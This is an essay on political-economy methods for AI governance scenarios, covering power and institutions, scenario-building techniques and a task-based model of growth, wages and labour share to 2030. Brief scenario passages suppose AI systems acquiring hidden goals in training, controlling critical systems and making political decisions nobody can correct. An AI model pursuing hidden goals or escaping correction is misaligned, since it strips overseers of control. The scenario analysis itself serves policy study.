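# Political-economy analysis of long-run AI governance scenarios

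## What political economy adds to thinking about AI's long-run future

Political economy is the study of how economic interests and political power shape each other and the rules a society adopts. Scholars have used it to explain why some countries protect property and others do not, how Britain became an electoral democracy, and why poor countries often retain rules that keep them poor. More recently, some economists and political scientists have applied it to advanced AI. They ask whose incomes AI would raise or lower, who would gain power, what laws those people would then want, and whether rival states could agree on limits and stick to them.

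Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The first term describes what the technology can do and the second describes its effects, a distinction that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal maintain in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. A country could have AGI without such a transformation if, for example, its laws forbade most uses or its power grid could not run the data centres. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists some of the factors that can affect whether AGI transforms an economy: who owns the infrastructure, who can get energy and computing power, how markets work, and what regulators do.

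### Why a technical forecast is not enough

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the country would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. In May 1994 it had 99, about an eighth of the low estimate, and no utility had ordered a new plant since 1978. The reactors had had problems, but they were improving. Gielecki and Hewlett report in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* that average output rose from 57 per cent of full capacity in 1987 to more than 70 per cent in 1991. They attribute the end of the expansion to slower growth in electricity demand, rising running costs, tighter safety rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the lack of a permanent site for waste, and opposition to nearby plants from people who supported nuclear power in the abstract.

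In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht treats the same history as mainly a story of politics holding back a good technology. That is a stronger claim than the list supports, since weak demand would have cut orders under any government. Leicht's other example, American ports, is clearer. They could automate, as ports in rival countries already have, but a dockworkers' union was strong enough to stop it. An engineer could not have predicted either outcome from the machines alone.

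Economists' own forecasts about AI point the same way. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI professionals, forecasters with strong records and members of the public for the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and then for growth and employment in each case. This let the researchers split expert disagreement into a part that comes from different views of AI progress and a part that comes from different views of what a given level of AI would do to the economy. The second part was the larger. Someone who learned today exactly which level AI would reach in 2030 would have settled the smaller half of the argument. (Perhaps not quite so small: the three cases fix capability only up to 2030, while the economic forecasts run to 2050, so some of the disagreement about "effects" may really concern what AI can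 do in the 2030s and 2040s.)

Even a good forecast of AI's economic effects does not show which policies governments will adopt. In the same survey, 71.8 per cent of the economists supported a retraining programme for workers who lose their jobs to automation. They gave it a 10 per cent chance of becoming policy, according to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Governments may not enact what experts recommend, so predicting policy requires a theory of who has power and what they want.

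### Forecasts, scenarios and models

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, usually a number worked out from past and present data. For instance, the median respondent in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year.

A scenario describes a future that would matter if it happened, even if it is not the most likely one, and OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* notes that any single scenario may be quite improbable. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which British officials use to test policies, sets out five futures and assigns no likelihood to any of them. In two of the five, AI reaches the same level, matching most people at most cognitive tasks. In one of these, labour markets adjust and the economy booms, while in the other, firms push people out of most tasks and the profits largely go abroad. The designers chose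 these outcomes, so the pair does not prove that both are possible, but it does show that a forecast of AI capability leaves out how labour markets respond and where the profits go.

Economists can also make a forecast that assumes a scenario without predicting that the scenario will happen. When asked to assume rapid AI progress, the economists in the survey raised their median growth forecast to 3.5 per cent a year. They also became less certain, and gave an 80 per cent chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1 and 7 per cent.

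A model is a set of assumptions precise enough to calculate with. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, offers a very small one. In the industrial economy output is

Y = A F(K, L)

where A stands for technology, K for capital such as buildings and equipment, L for labour, and F for the rule that turns these inputs into output. Firms can keep adding capital, but the supply of workers grows slowly, so labour is the bottleneck and wages rise as technology improves. With AGI and robots to match, Korinek rewrites the equation as

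Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M stands for machines that can do anything a worker can. The plus sign carries the argument. It means that a unit of M replaces a unit of L exactly, so once firms can build M without limit labour is no longer scarce. Growth speeds up, and a worker can earn no more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Put something weaker in place of the plus sign, so that some tasks still need a person, and wages may rise instead.

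Two competent economists can publish very different growth figures without either having made a mistake. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) traces the gap between the optimistic and the cautious models to their assumptions about how many tasks AI covers, how far it complements people, how quickly firms reorganise around it, and whether it speeds up innovation. Using a model's default settings does not make the result neutral either. The team behind International Futures, a computer simulation of global trends, calls its default run the Base Case and points out that this is itself a scenario.

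A governance scenario describes a future, including who controls advanced AI, under what rules, and how that came about. Extended scenario analysis, as the term is used here, follows such a scenario past the arrival of advanced AI, through later rounds of economic and political response. The British scenarios, by contrast, stop at 2030 and assume no new policy from the UK government, which is sensible when officials want a fixed background to test their own policies against. That assumption breaks down over several decades, because a government that faces mass job losses will respond, and its response will change who is rich and who is organised ten years later.

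Extending an analysis further makes its conclusions less certain, because each added step could be wrong. If an analyst is 80 per cent sure of each of five steps, given the steps before it, the probability that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. The results of an extended analysis are therefore best read as "if these assumptions hold, this follows", and the useful findings tend to be about which step matters most.

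### The causal chain

AI development, the economy and politics affect one another in a loop. AI capability changes output and incomes. Incomes, together with control of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on), change who holds political power, which shapes national policy. National policies then interact internationally, through rivalry or agreement, and the result changes how countries and companies develop AI, which in turn changes its capability.

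Most of this descends from Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, who wanted to know why some countries stay poor. They distinguish de jure power, which a constitution or other political institution grants, from de facto power, which a group has because it is rich or because it can organise a revolt or a protest. Whoever has more of the two together gets the economic rules they prefer, and those rules decide who is rich in the next period. With t for the current period, the part of their scheme that matters most for AI is

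resources(t) → de facto power(t) → economic institutions(t) → resources(t+1)

Without outside shocks, this arrangement tends to persist because the rich have power and use it to stay rich. Change comes from shocks that shift the balance of power, and the three economists name new technology as one. Their example is England, where no group could match the king's power until the sixteenth century, royal successions aside. Then a changing land market and the growth of Atlantic trade enriched landowners and merchants, and the conflicts of the seventeenth century ended with limits on the Crown and firmer property rights.

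AI calls for two changes to the scheme. It should treat control of compute separately from income, because whoever controls compute can decide who else gets to use the technology. The chain should also include effects between countries. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the international environment as an outside influence on a country, but with AI, one country's rules may quickly alter another's choices. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) describes one way this could happen. If production comes to need few workers, it can move easily, so a country that taxes or regulates AI may lose the industry to a more lenient one. Voters who want a share of the gains, or human control over important decisions, might find both hard to get while other countries undercut them. The paper describes this future as far from certain.

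Historians who reject technological determinism like to say that a technology only opens a door. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind replied that military and economic competition then forces societies through it, because a group that declines a useful technology loses ground to one that adopts it. The historians base their case on close study of how people actually made decisions, including the dead ends and rival designs, and they worry that talk of inevitability robs citizens of a say. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a society facing weak competition can refuse a technology and live with the result, but it loses more by refusing as competition grows. An agreement between rivals would be valuable largely because it would weaken that pressure.

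The chain also has a known weakness. It focuses mostly on money because, as Acemoglu and colleagues admit, nobody has a satisfactory theory of when groups manage to act together. The dockworkers' power to stop port automation, for example, came from collective action rather than wealth.

### Equilibrium, public goods, collective action and commitment

An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour while everyone else carries on as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of Bob and Sally, who would each value a local radio station at 100. The station costs 150. If they split the cost, each ends up 25 ahead. If one pays alone, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. So each is better off not paying, whatever the other does, and they get no station. This outcome is an equilibrium even though both would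 prefer to split the cost, which shows that an equilibrium can be stable without being good for anyone in it.

The radio station is a public good, and so is a streetlight. If Bob puts up a streetlight, he cannot stop Sally from seeing by it, and her using it leaves him no less light. Economists use the term only for goods with both features, regardless of who pays for them.

A collective action problem arises when everyone would be better off if all did their part, but conflicting interests may leave them all worse off. The problem is harder to solve in larger groups. *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes David Hume's example of a meadow that needs draining. Two neighbours can drain it together because each knows that the project will fail if he drops out, but a thousand owners can't because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the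 rest.

A commitment problem is another kind of obstacle, and it can prevent a deal even between only two parties. It arises when one side will later have both the power and the motive to break the bargain. For example, a medieval king wants merchants to invest so that he can tax them, and he promises not to seize their goods. The merchants know he can seize them anyway once the warehouses are full, so they do not invest. Both sides lose, even if the king meant his promise when he made it. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that because the powerful cannot bind themselves to share the gains, societies do not simply choose the rules that make the economy largest and then divide the proceeds.

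*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) applied the idea to states. Both sides lose something in a war, so under broad conditions some settlement exists that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that one reason they sometimes fail to reach it is that they cannot trust each other to keep it. A rising power may offer fair terms now, but it cannot guarantee that it will not demand more once it is stronger, so a declining rival may prefer to fight early.

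These ideas come from four bodies of work. Growth theory, which runs from Robert Solow's 1956 model of saving and investment to Paul Romer's 1990 work on ideas, describes how an economy turns inputs and inventions into output. The economics of institutions studies what Douglass North called "the rules of the game in a society". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, noted that these rules are almost by definition persistent and yet sometimes change. The bargaining theory of war tries to explain why states fail to reach settlements that would avoid war. Arms-control and environmental treaty theory examines which promises states will make and keep with no authority above them. In the case of climate change, every nation ends up worse off than if all had cut their emissions.

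### The starting point in late 2026

Any scenario written now begins with AI that can work alone for long stretches. In February 2026 leading models could finish, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, up from roughly four minutes in March 2024. The Government Office for Science takes these figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and warns that they cover only software and don't imply that AI can work as independently on other tasks. Capability has kept rising since February, so the current figure for software is at least 12 hours.

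Control of AI is concentrated, with a few large companies dominating the most advanced models. The biggest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. The United States and China lead, with Chinese firms ahead in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Use has also spread quickly, with ChatGPT growing from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025.

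Incomes have changed much less, or at least less visibly. Karger and colleagues review labour-market studies with conflicting results. Employment of young workers has fallen in the American occupations most exposed to AI, but Danish data show a similar fall with no strong link to whether a firm uses the technology. AI's route to political power through compute is therefore further along than its route through incomes, and analysts who wait for wage statistics before considering power may be tracking the slower route.

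The economists in the survey put the chance of moderate AI progress by 2030 at 47 per cent and the chance of rapid progress at 14 per cent. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before most of this year's advances.

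## Choosing the question, the horizon and the set of futures

An analysis of AI's long-run effects starts with a decision somebody has to make. For example, a medium-sized country with no leading AI company might have to decide whether to join an international limit on training the most powerful AI. Its government wants to know what the limit would cost and whether the large powers would keep to it. The analyst then chooses which futures to describe by whether they could change the government's decision. Robots might transform farming by 2050, but the scenarios can leave farming out if it would not affect that decision.

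Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave, at the median, an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, points out that these similar-sounding questions produced answers 69 years apart. It recommends asking separately when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably changes jobs, productivity or relations between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. For a limit on training, the date when the capability first exists matters most, because a dangerous model poses risks even before it is sold. For a pension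 reform, the date when jobs change matters more.

The horizon should cover the years in which the decision is binding, plus enough time for other people to react. Governments might take five years to negotiate a limit on training and reopen it after fifteen, so 2050 is a sensible horizon. The Government Office for Science's scenarios stop at 2030, but it adds a few points about 2040, and even these make the scenarios look different. In the mildest, Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, and by 2030 job losses are mostly confined to junior and routine roles. By 2040, AI might have brought that world only modest gains, like those from computers in the 1990s. A sudden breakthrough might also have caught its institutions unprepared, or China might have overtaken the United States.

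The analyst then lists every factor that could change the answer and keeps those that are both important and uncertain. Important but predictable factors, such as population ageing, belong in every scenario.

### What can no longer stay fixed

An analyst can usually treat constitutions, borders and property rights as fixed over four years, but that assumption is risky over twenty-five. A 1985 forecast for 2010 that held borders fixed would have included the Soviet Union and two Germanies. Property rights can change as quickly. Britain nationalised its coal industry in 1947 and privatised it in 1994, and the ownership of large data centres could change by law more than once before 2050. Constitutions determine who can vote and what courts can forbid, and those rules may come under strain if governments stop depending on most people's work and taxes.

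Human control, meaning that people can still correct AI systems or switch them off, is the least safe of these assumptions. The Government Office for Science drops it before 2030 in Take-Off, its fastest scenario, where AI systems have picked up hidden goals during training and hold significant control over critical systems. It would be odd for an analysis that runs twenty years longer to take human control for granted.

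Each extra factor with three possible values triples the number of futures, so the analyst should add one only where it could change the decision. A scenario can keep existing constitutions and borders if changing them would not affect that decision.

### Capability and institutions as separate factors

Scenario builders often start with how capable AI becomes and derive much of the rest from that. The team at the Government Office for Science generally assumed that people use AI more as it becomes more capable. It conceded that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could keep use of very capable AI low, but none of its five scenarios shows this. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, left rapid uptake and job losses off its core list of uncertainties because it thought they depended largely on other factors, chiefly what AI can do.

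By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI is a transformative technology but expect how fast people and organisations change, more than progress in capability, to determine how fast society does. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasted AI with visions of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. It counts even electricity as "normal". The 2026 piece charts opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Those who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, repeats the trio's example from medicine,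 in which AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and the useful question is whether anyone can redesign the trials.

History gives some support to Kapoor and colleagues' argument. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption, according to Sarma and colleagues. They also give reasons to doubt that AI will follow the same pattern. Cloud services can distribute software almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help organisations remove obstacles to its own use. The user numbers do not refute Kapoor and colleagues, because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital. But electrification is an imperfect guide to AI, because electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them.

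Since the evidence doesn't settle the matter, scenarios should treat capability and institutional change as separate factors. The combination of very capable AI and slow-moving institutions has been neglected, but it is important for political economy because AI could shift power for years before its effects appeared in wages.

### Two-axis grids

The simplest way to build a set of futures is to choose two uncertainties, give each a few values and write one future for every combination. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, does this with two values for one uncertainty and four for the other.

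| Geopolitical outcome | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The team chose these futures for their impact rather than their probability, and revised them after 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. Each begins with a short story, followed by the assumptions behind it. For the coalition of democracies to come out ahead, for instance, the United States has to keep its lead in research and talent, its allies have to help keep advanced chips from rivals, and developers have to make AGI reliable. A technical lead also has to bring an advantage, and Pavel and colleagues acknowledge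 that a country following close behind might get most of the benefit.

Readers can remember a grid, which is an advantage with busy ministers. This one has a weakness, though, because one of its axes is the geopolitical outcome. Pavel and colleagues say their scenarios demonstrate that the degree of centralisation is crucial to that outcome. But they built the grid with all four outcomes in both columns, so any support for the claim has to come from the interviews and the arguments. They also warn that the axes affect each other. For example, a government's export controls can centralise development, and cheaper training can spread it out again.

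### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis handles more than two uncertainties. The analyst lists several factors, gives each a few values, treats every combination as a candidate future, and then removes the combinations that contradict themselves. For the country considering a limit on training, the factors in 2050 might be:

- **AI capability:** tools that need supervision, AGI, or superintelligence.
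- **Control of compute:** many companies in many countries, a few companies, or one government.
- **Work:** most adults live mainly on wages, about half do, or few do.
- **Political decisions in the leading countries:** voters make them, a small group of people does, or AI systems that nobody can correct do.
- **Relations between states:** rivalry between equals in AI, a binding agreement, or one state far ahead.

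Five factors with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. Checking every combination for contradictions would be slow, so the analyst checks pairs of values instead. Five factors make ten pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of values, so the analyst makes 90 quick judgements. Ruling out one pair of values removes the 27 futures that contain it, because the other three factors can each take any of three values.

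Four pairs look inconsistent. If AI is still a tool that needs supervision, it is hard to see why few adults would live on wages, so 27 futures are removed. Such tools also cannot be making political decisions that nobody can correct. This rules out 27 futures, but nine were already removed, so the count falls by another 18. If many countries share the compute, no state is far ahead, and if one government controls the compute, its rivals are not its equals. These last two pairs remove 22 futures each, leaving 154.

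The set should keep futures that combine superintelligence with a world where most adults still live on wages, even though ruling them out would remove another 21. A country could reserve jobs for people by law, and Kapoor and colleagues dispute that capability decides what happens to work. If analysts remove everything that feels unlikely, they will end up with the future they already expected.

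The next step is to get from 154 to a handful. In 28 of them AI never gets beyond supervised tools, so a limit on the most powerful AI may hardly bind, and one scenario can stand for all 28. From the other 126 the analyst can pick four so that every value in the list appears somewhere in the set, and any two scenarios differ in at least three factors. One selection that passes both tests is:

| Scenario | AI capability | Control of compute | Live mainly on wages | Political decisions | Relations between states |
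|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful tools | Supervised tools | Many companies and countries | Most adults | Voters | Equal rivals |
| Company boom | AGI | A few companies | Few adults | A small group | Equal rivals |
| Protected work | AGI | A few companies | Most adults | Voters | Agreement |
| One power | Superintelligence | One government | Few adults | A small group | One state far ahead |
| Lost control | Superintelligence | Many companies and countries | About half | AI systems | Equal rivals |

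The Company boom and Protected work futures have the same AI, controlled by the same actors, so comparing them shows how much depends on politics. The counts of futures are not probabilities. For example, AGI or superintelligence appears in 126 of the 154 surviving futures because of how the analyst divided up the factor.

Real teams have followed much the same steps. The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 by taking the two extremes of each of five uncertainties, which made 32 combinations. It cut these to 13 by testing the outcomes against each other, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition separates labour displacement from adoption, which makes six axes: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each runs from 1 to 5. The Slow Burn scenario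 scores 1 for capability, adoption and displacement, 3 for distribution and cooperation, and 4 for security. Even a capability score of 1 stands for AI well beyond that of mid-2026.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine that mattered for large decisions and were as causally independent as possible. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gave 512 combinations. The Centre removed those containing pairs or triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. For example, it excluded any future with a US-China arms race but no AI that can automate AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI a national security priority without such AI. This exclusion alone removes 128 combinations, and it rests on a guess about how governments behave rather than a logical contradiction.

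Another exclusion shows how easily the method can go wrong. The team ruled out any future that combined a clear front-runner (one developer at least a year ahead of its competitors) with a narrow American lead over China, unless it also included an international agreement. The team defines a narrow lead as less than a year in its list of factors, but describes it as at least a year when explaining the exclusion. Under the definition in the list, the two conflict if the front-runner is American but not if it is Chinese. The team also left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It said it did this because misuse was more relevant to policy, not because such futures were unlikely. That is a reasonable way to save space, as long as nobody then cites the set as evidence that open models lead to misuse.

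### Branching narratives

A branching narrative follows one storyline to an event and then splits. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* uses this structure for five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates its development.

In Plateau, progress slows and money runs short, until a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and by 2029 people have cheap, modest AI tools for everyday use. In the other, the run succeeds. A rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and outsiders remove its safeguards. A wave of automated hacking follows, and the United States, the EU and China ban the open release of large models.

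Branching scenarios make causes easy to trace and can show when a decision would still have mattered. In the second ending, campaigners call for regulation before the safeguards fail, but governments value open models for public services and do nothing. A single storyline, such as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), cannot show what would have followed from the other choice. Branches also let a team include both sides of a disagreement. The Centre for Future Generations first assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some of its outside experts thought a long stand-off was just as plausible, so Arms Race has an ending for each.

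Scenarios with specific dates can become outdated, but the dates also make them easy to check. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026. AI has kept improving, so anyone using the scenario today has to move the stall to a later year.

### Backcasting from a desired future

In backcasting, participants start with a future they want and work out what must have happened to get there. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day backcasting workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in June 2024. Its 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, officials and two former members of Congress. The organisers gave them two futures set in 2045. In Rising Choir, an AI tool gathers billions of people's opinions so that they can govern themselves directly, from local decisions to treaties. Robots do more than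 95 per cent of daily tasks, and the world economy is twenty times larger. In The Singularis, people with and without AI implants live in harmony and work ten hours a week.

In the morning, two groups imagined they had written a 2045 bestseller explaining how one of these worlds had come about, and a journalist interviewed them about it. Over lunch they heard three historical case studies, on technologies that displaced workers, the booms and crashes around technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In the afternoon they revised their stories.

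Participants spent most of the morning disputing the scenarios. The Rising Choir group doubted that the economy could grow twentyfold, pointing out that new technology has not always raised productivity and that populations will shrink in China and elsewhere. Twentyfold growth between 2025 and 2045 would require about 16 per cent a year. After lunch the discussion widened. The Rising Choir group did not expect the system of sovereign states to disappear, but it imagined people around the world connecting under rules that no national government had written. The Singularis group discussed regulation, investment and the possibility that large companies could use licensing rules to keep out competitors.

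Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, but they did not measure its effect. The participants had already had a morning's practice, and might have broadened their discussion without the case studies. The organisers suggest comparing workshops that use case studies with workshops that don't. They also say that future participants should write their own scenarios and that a wider range of people should take part. Most of the 12 participants already had some connection to RAND or the Long Run Institute. The organisers say the scenarios also need more detail and data, including on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

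Backcasting is good for finding early steps that people would otherwise miss. It can't show that the desired future is likely, or that everyone wants it. Several participants in the Singularis group objected to the ten-hour week because some people like their work, or the status that comes with it.

### What the existing sets leave out

| Set | Organised by | Futures | People consulted | Chosen for |
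|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Centralisation and geopolitical outcome | 8 | 26 interviews | Size of impact |
| Centre for Future Generations | Speed and centralisation, from nine factors | 5, with two endings each | 20 experts | Relevance to policy |
| Government Office for Science | Six scored axes | 5 | More than 70 experts for the first edition | Contrast |
| Lempert and colleagues | Desired worlds in 2045 | 2 | 12 participants | Desirability |

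None of the four teams estimated how likely its futures were. For the country considering a limit on training, the British set is probably the most useful, because it covers what happens to a country that buys its AI from abroad. In its Transformation Economy future, for example, most profits go overseas and Britain comes to depend more on the United States. Pavel and colleagues sort outcomes by whether the United States or its adversaries gain, so readers learn little about other countries. But they include futures in which development halts, which the British set lacks. The country would need to draw on both sets and do its own work to extend the result to 2050.

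The review by Sarma and colleagues found larger gaps in the field. It is mostly about forecasting and is not a systematic review. Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked. Its main criticism is that nobody can yet tell which methods work. AGI has not arrived by most definitions, so forecasters have no track record on it, and an earlier study of 95 predictions about AI could not distinguish experts' predictions from amateurs'. Single teams or individuals produce most of the influential models, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. One limitation of the review is that it largely assumes investment and progress will continue and does not work out what would follow if they stalled.

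Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the industry's planning. Scenarios might have a similar effect. For example, officials who read only about AI races may prepare for one.

Sarma and colleagues think that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because a forecast rarely shows what difference a decision would make. A minister who learns that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a policy would change that to 10 or 30. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask conditional questions and combine the answers with scenarios. A country considering a limit on training would want to know how much later AGI would arrive if the United States and China both agreed to it, and if only one of them did.

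## Calculating growth, wages and who owns the gains

A country deciding whether to join a limit on AI training needs to know how much growth it would give up and who would have received the gains. Economists usually start from a task-based model, which splits work into many tasks that machines take over one at a time. The model can therefore describe the long period in which machines do some of the work and people do the rest. Korinek's equation Y = A F(K, L + M) instead treats work as a single job that machines either can or can't do.

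### The task-based model

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a fairly standard version. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In their model the economy combines tasks into total output:

Y = [ Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, yᵢ is how much of task i people and machines do, ωᵢ is the share of total spending that went to that task before AI, and Σ means a sum over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, more of one task is a poor substitute for another. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses but no extra nurses can't treat many more patients.

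Either labour or capital can do a task, if the technology exists:

yᵢ = A bᵢ ℓᵢ + cᵢ kᵢ

The amounts of labour and capital that firms assign to task i are ℓᵢ and kᵢ, and bᵢ and cᵢ are how productive each is at it. A is the stock of ideas, which makes workers better at everything. Because of the plus sign, a firm simply picks the cheaper of the two. If w is the wage and r is the rental price of capital, one unit of the task costs

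the smaller of w/(A bᵢ) and r/cᵢ

If a lawyer charges 100 dollars to review a contract and an AI system can do it with 5 dollars' worth of computing, the firm uses the AI. It would go back to the lawyer if demand pushed the price of computing, r, up more than twentyfold.

The value of σ decides how far the tasks that machines can't do hold back growth. Suppose machines do half of all tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, and every worker moves to the other half. With σ at 0.5, output quadruples and then stops growing. For σ below 1, the ceiling is (1 − f)^(1/(σ−1)) times the starting level, where f is the share of tasks that machines do. If σ is close to zero, the same change only doubles output, because output can grow only as much as the remaining tasks do, and the freed workers double those. As σ approaches 1, the ceiling rises without limit. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, but published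 estimates run from below 1 to above it, which makes any long-run result very uncertain.

AI enters the model through five numbers:

- **m** is the fraction of the economy's tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay.
- **d** is the fraction of that work for which people actually use AI.
- **a** is the productivity gain when they do, in logarithms, so that 0.45 means 57 per cent.
- **ψ** (psi) is the share of AI use in which the AI does the work alone and doesn't just help a worker.
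- **ρ** (rho) is the number of new human tasks that appear for each one machines take over.

The gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, is then roughly

0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is the labour share before AI. With m = 0.30, d = 0.40 and a = 0.45, this comes to 0.032, or about 3 per cent.

Neither ψ nor ρ appears in that formula, but both affect how income is divided between workers and capital. When a firm hands a task to a machine, the task's whole wage bill moves to capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. To a first approximation, the labour share falls by a fraction (1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d of its starting level. With ρ = 0.25 and ψ = 0.75, it falls by 6.75 per cent of its initial 60 per cent, or about four percentage points. A technology that replaces many people but saves little on each, which economists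 call so-so automation, can therefore leave workers worse off even though the economy is slightly richer.

### Three scenarios to 2030

The three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, with m at 0.14 and d at 0.10. The estimate for m comes from records of how people use Anthropic's own model, Claude, as a stand-in for AI in general. The estimate for d is a judgement based on Census Bureau surveys of firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions, with no probabilities attached.

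| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI does or helps with | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, against no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, against no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
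| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Capital income, against no AI | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which are management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62 per cent of American workers. People who lose these jobs have to look for work in other occupations, for instance as electricians, and the search takes time.

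In the extreme scenario output is 32 per cent higher, but workers as a group earn almost the same as they would without AI, because the labour share is 45 per cent instead of 60. If output without AI is 100, workers receive 0.45 × 132 = 59.4 instead of 60, which is about 1 per cent less. Most of that loss comes from rounding. With a labour share of 45.2 per cent and output 32.4 per cent higher, the shortfall is 0.3 per cent. Korinek and colleagues add up the wage bills directly and get a gain of 0.5 per cent. The average wage is 9.7 per cent higher, but 88.1 per cent of the labour force has a job instead of 96.2 per cent, so the total wage bill changes by a factor of 1.097 × 88.1 / 96.2 = 1.005.

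Total pay stays flat because cognitive workers' combined pay falls by 31 per cent while everyone else's rises by nearly the same amount of money. The team calculates that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together, would restore cognitive workers' income and leave the rest of the economy more than 20 per cent ahead. No country has made transfers of that size in response to a new technology.

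The wage results also depend heavily on how quickly investors supply new capital. The team assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its rental price. If it grew by only 1 per cent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 per cent below the no-AI path, whereas if investors supplied any amount at the old return, the wage would be 30.1 per cent above that path. When investment is slow, compensating the losers can also take most of the gains. In one run, the team combined the substantial scenario's capabilities with slow investment and the extreme scenario's disruption to workers. GDP rose by 7.2 per cent, and holding cognitive workers' income steady would have taken 84 per cent of the increase.

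Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how fast wages adjust. If their pay falls at once to whatever level keeps them employed, it drops by 42 per cent in the extreme scenario and few lose their jobs. If pay adjusts very slowly, it holds up, but 24 per cent are unemployed.

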